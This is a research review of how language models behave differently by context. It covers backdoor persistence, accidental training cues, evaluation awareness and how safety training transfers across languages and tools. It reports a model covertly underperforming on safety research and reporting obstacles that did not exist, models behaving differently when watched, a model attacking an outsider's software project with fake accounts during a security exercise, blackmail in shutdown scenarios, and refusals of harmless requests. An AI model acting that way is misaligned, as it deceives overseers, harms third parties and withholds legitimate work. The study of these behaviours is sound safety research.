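The pirate answers probably worked because they required a large change. A backdoored model already answers untagged requests helpfully, so training it on ordinary answers produces fairly small errors. Training it on pirate speech produces large errors on every request, and no example shows that tagged requests should be an exception. The new style therefore spread to tagged requests and displaced the planted response.

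Training the models to speak like pirates suppressed the backdoor but didn't erase it, much as abilities can survive beneath a thin wrapper. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, it faded early in the corrective training and came back as that training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this, so a single test partway through such training could be misleading.

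Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. Training at the higher rate also lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers think further training would recover most of the lost performance, but they didn't test this.

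These results don't establish whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. The only backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about one person's replication, reports that small models acquired and lost backdoors almost instantly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from pretraining could survive later training on clean data, that they persisted more strongly in larger models, and that the design of the planted data also mattered.

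The amount of training used to plant the backdoors may explain some of the disagreement. In the Llama experiments, backdoors generally lasted longer when the researchers had spent more training on planting them, and training on ordinary answers easily removed the backdoors from three models made by other people. But the amount can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model that kept its backdoor had trained on 37 million tokens of planting data, while the one that mostly lost it had trained on 127 million.

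## Context-dependent behaviour found in released models

Commercial training data can create triggers that nobody planted. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked the model about a similar sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

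Behaviour like this has at least three possible explanations. The model may react to an accidental cue, a surface feature that happened to accompany the behaviour in training. Such a cue can change the behaviour even when the meaning of the request stays the same. The model may instead apply a learned value unevenly, as when a model trained to avoid harm becomes wary of harmless work that looks dangerous. In that case, the behaviour should depend on what the request means, however it is worded. Or the model may follow a strategy, changing its behaviour because of how it expects people to respond, in which case the behaviour should depend on who is watching. Haiku's arithmetic answers seem to depend on a cue, because "correct" and "true" mean the same here and the model gains nothing by contradicting itself.

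### Accidental cues from separate datasets

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. Each dataset also has incidental features, such as formal vocabulary or a particular phrasing of questions. If a feature is rare in the other datasets, it predicts the behaviour, and the model can learn to produce the behaviour when the feature appears. The other datasets then act as contrastive data. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training.

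Some of the results are odd. A parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room wrote to Claude Opus 4.5, which treated the message as an amusing riddle. GPT-5.1 responded with a Python program to a list of things to do in different weather, apparently because the list kept repeating "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, calling it dangerous and probably illegal.

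Murray and colleagues found these cases with a search program called SURF. It starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a pool of features that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or about cars. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The program sends them to the model under test, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight:

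w(a) = the sum of the scores of all kept prompts that have feature a

In the next round, the program draws features in proportion to their weights. A feature that appears in three kept prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 70, has a weight of 240. The program therefore draws it four times as often as a feature that appears in only one kept prompt, with a score of 60.

The table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts from each search that produced the failure.

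| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Ignoring needs such as distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

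These are failure rates on prompts selected by a search, not in ordinary use. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel. With ten rounds of 360 prompts per search, that would make 54,000 prompts, of which they kept 75. A model that failed on only one prompt in 720 could therefore score 100%. A low score is also ambiguous, because the search may have worked badly for that behaviour, as Murray and colleagues suspect it may have for mathematics.

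However, the failures recurred when the prompts were reworded. For nine of the searches, the researchers rephrased each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Most of the average failure rates were in the tens of percent, only slightly below those for the original wording. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models reduced the failures considerably but didn't eliminate them.

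Since rephrasing made so little difference, most of these triggers were probably broader than an exact phrase. That makes a case like Sonnet's refusal harder to explain than Haiku's arithmetic. Sonnet may have learned to refuse when it sees financial vocabulary, or it may have a general aversion to fraud that it applies too widely. Telling which is right would require Anthropic's training data, which outsiders don't have.

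### Tracing a cue to the training data

The Allen Institute for AI published all of the training data for its model Tülu 3, so researchers can check it. Murray and colleagues built a second program, TURF, to trace a bad answer back to the training examples that may have caused it. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. When TURF is given a bad answer, a judge picks out the features that make it bad. TURF then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to those features and counts which kinds of prompt came with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count.

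Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a user uses formal words to ask a question about language. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. Coding answers therefore often follow formal prompts, but formal vocabulary is a cue for code only if formal prompts also usually lead to code. The distribution of the word "elucidate" supports this, since 85% of its roughly 2,000 uses in the training data are in a single coding dataset.

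Researchers can test whether a cue affects a model by changing the prompt. In one of the mathematics datasets used to train Tülu 3, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. The answers in that dataset use a Python algebra package 65% of the time. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the package's output. When researchers added LaTeX to other questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

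The researchers retrained Tülu 3 on different data to test whether particular examples caused a behaviour. Its original training set includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same form, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of the 250 examples made this mistake less common, as did adding questions in the same form about real inventions, with normal answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

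The added questions are contrastive data, which created or sharpened a trigger in the earlier experiments with digits and names. Here they corrected a trigger, because the two sets of examples differed only in whether the claim was true, and the model already knew which claims were true. Removing the whole set of 11,000 prompts also lowered the general rate of wrong denials, so the behaviour didn't come from the 250 examples alone.

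These retraining experiments left out reinforcement learning, but the published versions of Tülu 3 show how later training affected several other cues. Direct preference optimisation and RL strengthened some cues and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not remove them. The 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently affected, but the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions had learned the same cues.

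### Less effort on safety research

A model's behaviour can also depend on the purpose of its task. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used their flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published an investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in November.

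IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article about the investigation, describes the main test. OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

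OpenAI then left out certain runs to see which of them accounted for the gap.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubt lowered the model's effort even when it didn't write down a decision to do less. It doesn't prove this, because leaving out runs after the fact can unbalance a matched comparison, for example if a task drops out of the safety group but stays in the capabilities group. In a separate experiment that supports the link, the gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful.

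The same pattern appeared in everyday work, at much lower rates. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a newsletter post that quotes the investigation at length, gives figures from OpenAI employees' use of the model. The model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. It contained ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. In the coding test, most of the gap came from runs with no explicit decision, so the 0.25% figure is probably an underestimate of how often the model withheld help on safety requests.

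OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training continued. In certain tests, one grader scored quiet underperformance higher than either an open refusal or a complete answer. A fine-tuning dataset also made models more likely to invent permission restrictions and to stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted that dataset's effect on the parameters from the finished model, the gap disappeared and the model did more of the safety work. But further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible. Fine-tuning may have introduced the behaviour and reinforcement learning may then have made it more common, but OpenAI has not established this.

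The explanation that best fits these results is that the model applies a value unevenly. The tasks it withheld help on included training another model to evade monitoring, which could look harmful out of context. An accidental cue is also possible, because the two versions of each task differed only in wording, and words such as "monitor" or "jailbreak" might make the model cautious whatever the task. Testing it on tasks that use the vocabulary of safety research but contain nothing troubling would help to distinguish the two explanations.

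Strategy is a less likely explanation, but the evidence can't rule it out because a motive might not appear in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI searched a large amount of that reasoning and found no sign that the model was trying to hide its abilities or hold back safety research. The model also openly refused safety requests about three times as often as capabilities requests, which would make any reluctance easy to notice.

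Neel Nanda objects in the newsletter post that an overcautious model could still have said it was holding back. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report tests for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused safety research tasks openly. None of the four models tested committed confirmed sabotage. Caution explains why GPT-6 Astra did less work but not why it didn't say so. If the suspect grader did contribute, it could explain the silence, because it rewarded the model for doing less without disclosing it.

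### When the context is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input comes from a test. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so signs of recognition don't prove that the test's result is misleading.

Models can come to recognise evaluations more often without anyone training them to. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model from one large RL run. He also reported that some of the alignment training his group did with OpenAI at least doubled these signs in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

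OpenAI reported in September 2025 that teaching o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted had cut covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but cautioned that greater awareness of being tested might have affected the result. To see whether awareness could explain the whole fall, suppose the trained model recognised a fraction *a* of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. Its rate of covert actions in the other tests would then be 0.4%/(1 − a), which is 0.8% if it recognised half the tests, 4% if it recognised nine in ten, and the original 13% only if it recognised about 97%. So unless the model recognised nearly all the tests, the training also improved its behaviour in tests that it took for real use.

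Researchers usually measure *a* by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, as *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, explains. This misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its thinking, so the real difference may be larger. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs again, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

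Researchers have more often measured whether models recognise tests than whether that recognition changes their behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) name Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 as models whose awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model in some cases wrote substantially less of it, according to the system card as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The experimental Claude model behaved worse when tested, helping with a terrorist plot only when it knew its answer would be graded.

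Strategic behaviour is harder to rule out in these cases than in the earlier ones, because both models responded to being watched or graded. But they could also have learned a simple association. A model often trained with a visible grader can learn to behave differently when one appears, without planning for what the grader will do next. Researchers could test for a strategy by keeping the wording of the notice the same and changing what the monitoring leads to, since only a model following a strategy should respond to the consequences.

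Evaluation awareness also limits what developers can conclude from good results. OpenAI reports in the same system card that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company lists evaluation awareness as one of the limits on how well its alignment tests predict behaviour in other situations.

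### A suspected condition that made no difference

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person who runs the project to accept it.

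The model called the people it was targeting "personas" in its reasoning, which suggested that it might attack only when it believed its target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident without internet access. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped the record just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 statements to the summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions.

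The statements made no measurable difference to the attack rate. With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. They did change its answers when the researchers asked about the attack directly. With about four of them in place, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Only adding a section that instructed the model not to attack greatly reduced the attack rate, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

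The result has two limits. The researchers had already replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary before adding any statements, so they didn't measure the effect of those words. The attack rate was also too high to reveal a small change. If the log-odds of attacking fell from 8 to 5, the rate would fall only from 99.97% to 99.3%, a difference that 25 runs could not show. The statements may therefore have weakened the tendency slightly, but a belief that the target was simulated can't have been necessary for the attack, unless the model privately disbelieved both the summary and its own answers.

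The models' behaviour did depend on whether they were answering a question or carrying out the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between words and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would be the same weakness as when a correction learned in chat doesn't carry over to agent tasks. They couldn't test this explanation without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

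The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that helped a model finish its task. Anthropic found a similar bias in related incidents.

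Of the three explanations, an unevenly applied value fits this case best, because the model could state that the attack was harmful but rarely acted on that judgement. The replay is evidence against the model being cued by information that the target was simulated, although other features of a long task might act as cues. The model deceived the maintainer, but there is little evidence that it acted strategically towards the people testing it. In a larger set of simulated exercises, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs.

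That larger set had 100 scenarios, each with an authorised target and a chance to attack somebody else's software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-6 Astra made these attempts even though its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs. Financial Express reports that in AISI's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra, a statement that anything not listed was out of scope substantially reduced the attacks. Both models therefore responded to an explicit limit, although information about the target had not changed how often Mythos 5 attacked.

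Newer Claude models almost never attacked in these scenarios. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect one.

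## When safety training carries over to new contexts

Researchers test how far a correction carries over by training a model in one kind of context and testing it in another. The results range from nearly complete transfer to almost none. Transfer tends to be strong when the model already uses the same internal mechanisms in both contexts. It also depends on the content of the training examples, and the effects of training on some small datasets have carried over surprisingly far.

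### From English to other languages

Languages make a fairly clean test because researchers can translate a request without changing its meaning. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train six models on English text alone. Each of the 24,576 training prompts had a toxic continuation and a harmless one, and the training made the harmless one more likely. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to elicit toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each.

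The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because training updated only small adapters on them.

Li, Yong and Bach traced the transfer to individual units. In mGPT, 36 of 196,608 units responded to prompts that lead to toxic text and then raised the probability of toxic words. Some raised the probability of words with the same meaning in several languages at once. When the researchers reduced the activity of these units by hand, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Training on English had much the same effect, because it made the units less active for prompts in every language. In the terms used earlier, the gradient overlap between languages was high.

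The transfer was weaker for languages that the model represented less like English. The researchers measured this similarity with a retrieval test, which uses the model's internal activity to match a sentence to its English translation. Accuracy on the test had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages in which mGPT had seen the least text. A developer could run the test before any safety training to predict where English training will work less well.

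Toxic wording may be an easy case. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. A model can suppress a toxic word wherever it is about to appear, but to refuse a malicious request it has to work out what the request is for.

Later studies differ on how far refusal is shared across languages. Researchers often study refusal through a direction in a model's internal activity, which they find by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes earlier work that found nearly parallel directions in 14 languages, which suggests a single shared mechanism. But it notes that Yoruba was the only one of the 14 that clearly had little training text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that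 refusal is shared across languages in some model designs but breaks down in others.

According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only safety training did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about why safety training carries over poorly to low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* finds that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns behind safe behaviour in English, though its evidence is correlational. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* attributes the failure to a later step, in which models recognise harm but don't act on it. Both explanations may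 be right, but for different models. Recent work on tool use supports the second.

### From chat to tools

Models refuse harmful requests far less often when acting as agents than in chat, even when the wording is almost identical. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. The table shows the average and range across the eight models.

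| Setting | Average refusal rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 73–100% |
| Instructions to act as an agent, but no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools listed, with an instruction to answer in words | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools listed, with an instruction to use them | 53% | 10–79% |

Agent-style instructions made little difference by themselves. Listing the tools lowered refusals even when the prompt asked for an answer in words. Part of that prompt still encouraged tool calls, but the average refusal rate was only 77% even after the researchers removed this conflict.

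Refusals fell between chat and full tool use, by amounts ranging from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama-3.1-70B kept more of its refusals than Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-32B kept fewer than Qwen3-8B. The comparison between chat and tool use is slightly inexact, because a judge model scored the chat answers while a program checked the tool-use tests for harmful tool calls.

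The models registered harm in both chat and tool use, since the researchers could read from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful. But when tools were present, the signal had to be much stronger before a model refused. In all seven models where Rodríguez and colleagues checked, the units that contributed to the signal also differed partly between the two settings. Training that strengthens refusal in chat would therefore probably carry over only partly to tool use.

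Other measurements show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) counted only requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The requests were also worded differently, because the tool versions asked for particular tools.

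Command R 7B's 10% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used tools for only 11% of harmful requests and every call it made was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

A model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that when the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, made a forbidden tool call in 79.3% of the cases where its text refused. The rate was 1.0% for a Claude model given safety reminders.

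These studies compare finished models, and outsiders usually don't know how much of the safety training involved tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning seven open models without any tools, on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with normal answers. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 other harmful requests.

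| Model | Harmful requests that led to a tool call, before training | Fall after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points |

Chat training removed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the harmful calls, while these models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The results for the other four models were unclear. One produced garbled tool calls, two stopped using the tool for harmless requests and one used it noticeably less, so any fall in harmful calls might only reflect damage to tool use. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once and call the experiment a pilot, and fetching a page is a mild action compared with sending money. Still, the experiment is good evidence that chat training can partly carry over to tools, and that the extent depends heavily on the model.

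### Good behaviour, with reasons

Anthropic found this problem in its own models. In its tests of agentic misalignment, a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the models' safety training data, nearly all of which was chat without tools.

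They tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests, which offered opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
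| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, because every example in that dataset showed the model resisting a temptation much like the one in the tests. To get the better version, the researchers added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions while they generated the answers, then deleted the instructions before training. The resulting answers explained what was wrong with the tempting action, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored it.

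The advice set is less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model has no tools and nothing at stake. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced test results as good as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

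In a broader assessment covering many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence. Training a model on situations close to a test can stop the test from measuring how the model behaves in other situations.

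Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas did little unless another copy of Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should think and behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the untreated model's 22%.

Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model without enough safety training for a situation falls back on the ideas about AI systems it learned in pretraining, many of which come from science fiction.

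An informal study at Google DeepMind adds some support from another developer. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice that reflected a list of good traits. They tested it on long conversations with a deluded user, agent tasks that rewarded breaking rules, agent tasks that threatened the model's goals, and five-turn conversations with an adversary. The model improved on all four, with gains ranging from mild to substantial.

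These methods have limits. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied them to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. If it also used them for Mythos 5, they did not prevent the attacks in AISI's security exercise that July. The results are also harder to interpret because models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated.

### The same examples after different documents

Examples of good behaviour usually fit several rules, so what a model has already learned could affect which rule it learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's description of how it should behave.

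The simplest experiment used fine-tuning conversations in which the model preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A liking for affordable things would explain these preferences, as would a liking for American things or just a taste for those cheeses. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on different documents, one set explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American values. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations.

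The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. This is another case of underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data, but here the researchers chose which one training would find.

They then applied the method to agentic misalignment. The spec covered self-preservation and why good ends don't justify every means. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, while the tests were long tasks in which the model handled a company's email.

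| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misalignment | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents discussed the motives that the tests are designed to provoke, so the training differed from the tests in format but shared their subject. On Qwen3-32B, chat training with written reasoning also matched the results of training with the documents when it used enough examples, up to 80,000. For that model, the main benefit of the documents was to cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

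OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more discouraging result with a different kind of document. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. A third was trained on neither set. All three models were about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model, and later received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

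On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In chat tests, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and the kind of document made no consistent difference. In agent tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that training on stories about misalignment may make the subject more prominent, however the stories end.

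One difference is that OpenAI used no safety training after the documents, so the model had no examples of good conduct to interpret. In the Qwen experiments, documents alone were also much less effective than documents plus examples. But the lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed only by generic chat data. That advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. Their documents were much more varied than OpenAI's, which may have helped.

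A model can also learn to describe a principle without acting on it. Google DeepMind found that, after training on documents, its early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Even when training succeeds, its effect may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on question-and-answer examples. The documents' advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The original comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer examples only 0.19 million.

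### Rewarding traits

Reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. The grader rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A baseline model received the same amount of training on only the usual data.

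The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse than the baseline on three tests.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% contained only health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though it still cheated a good deal. A model trained on everything except health and science also improved on health tests.

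The larger experiment also tested honesty in tool use, which few studies have compared with honesty in chat under matched conditions. Scores on a test of deceptive tool use improved, although the added training did not target behaviour with tools.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the conversations themselves explained the gains by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original training significantly improved seven, so the gains depended on rewarding the traits.

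The trained model also refused more often, but this doesn't explain the improvement. It refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Among pairs of answers in which neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which should look less like tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. Either the model behaves somewhat better when it recognises a test, or the real conversations left less room for improvement.

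Contexts that seem new may still test the same trait. A coding test and a medical conversation look very different, but both may measure a model's honesty. The researchers accept this and treat it more as their hypothesis than as an objection. If a few traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour, then training a trait in one domain should improve behaviour in others, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

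### Why variety can produce a general rule

The experiments on numerical relations described earlier suggest why varied training might help. The small transformers memorised the relations when there were few, but learned a general method when there were many.

A simplified version shows what changes. Suppose each prompt contains 16 pairs of numbers x and y, where x is either 1 or −1 and y = wx plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope w is fixed within a prompt and varies between prompts, and the model has to estimate it. It could use either of two methods:

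- Memorise every slope that occurs in training, and answer with an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the 16 pairs.
- Calculate the slope directly as the average of xy, which works for any slope.

The noise in the direct calculation has a standard deviation of 0.5/√16 = 0.125. The table compares typical errors when the training slopes are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and the new slope lies halfway between two of them near the middle of that range.

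| Slopes in training | Memorising, on a training slope | Memorising, on a new slope | Direct calculation, on any slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 201 | about 0.125 | about 0.125 | 0.125 |

With three slopes, memorising them is much more accurate in training than direct calculation, so training favours it and the model fails on new slopes. With 201, the slopes are too close together to tell apart from 16 noisy pairs, so memorising no longer improves accuracy, even though it requires a list 67 times as long. The direct calculation is no more complex than before, and every training example strengthens it.

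Safety training on a few kinds of situation may resemble the first row, because a model can score well by learning what to do in each. As the situations multiply, one principle that covers them all becomes simpler by comparison. The analogy is loose because a single formula solves every regression task exactly, but nobody has shown that a similar one exists for good conduct.

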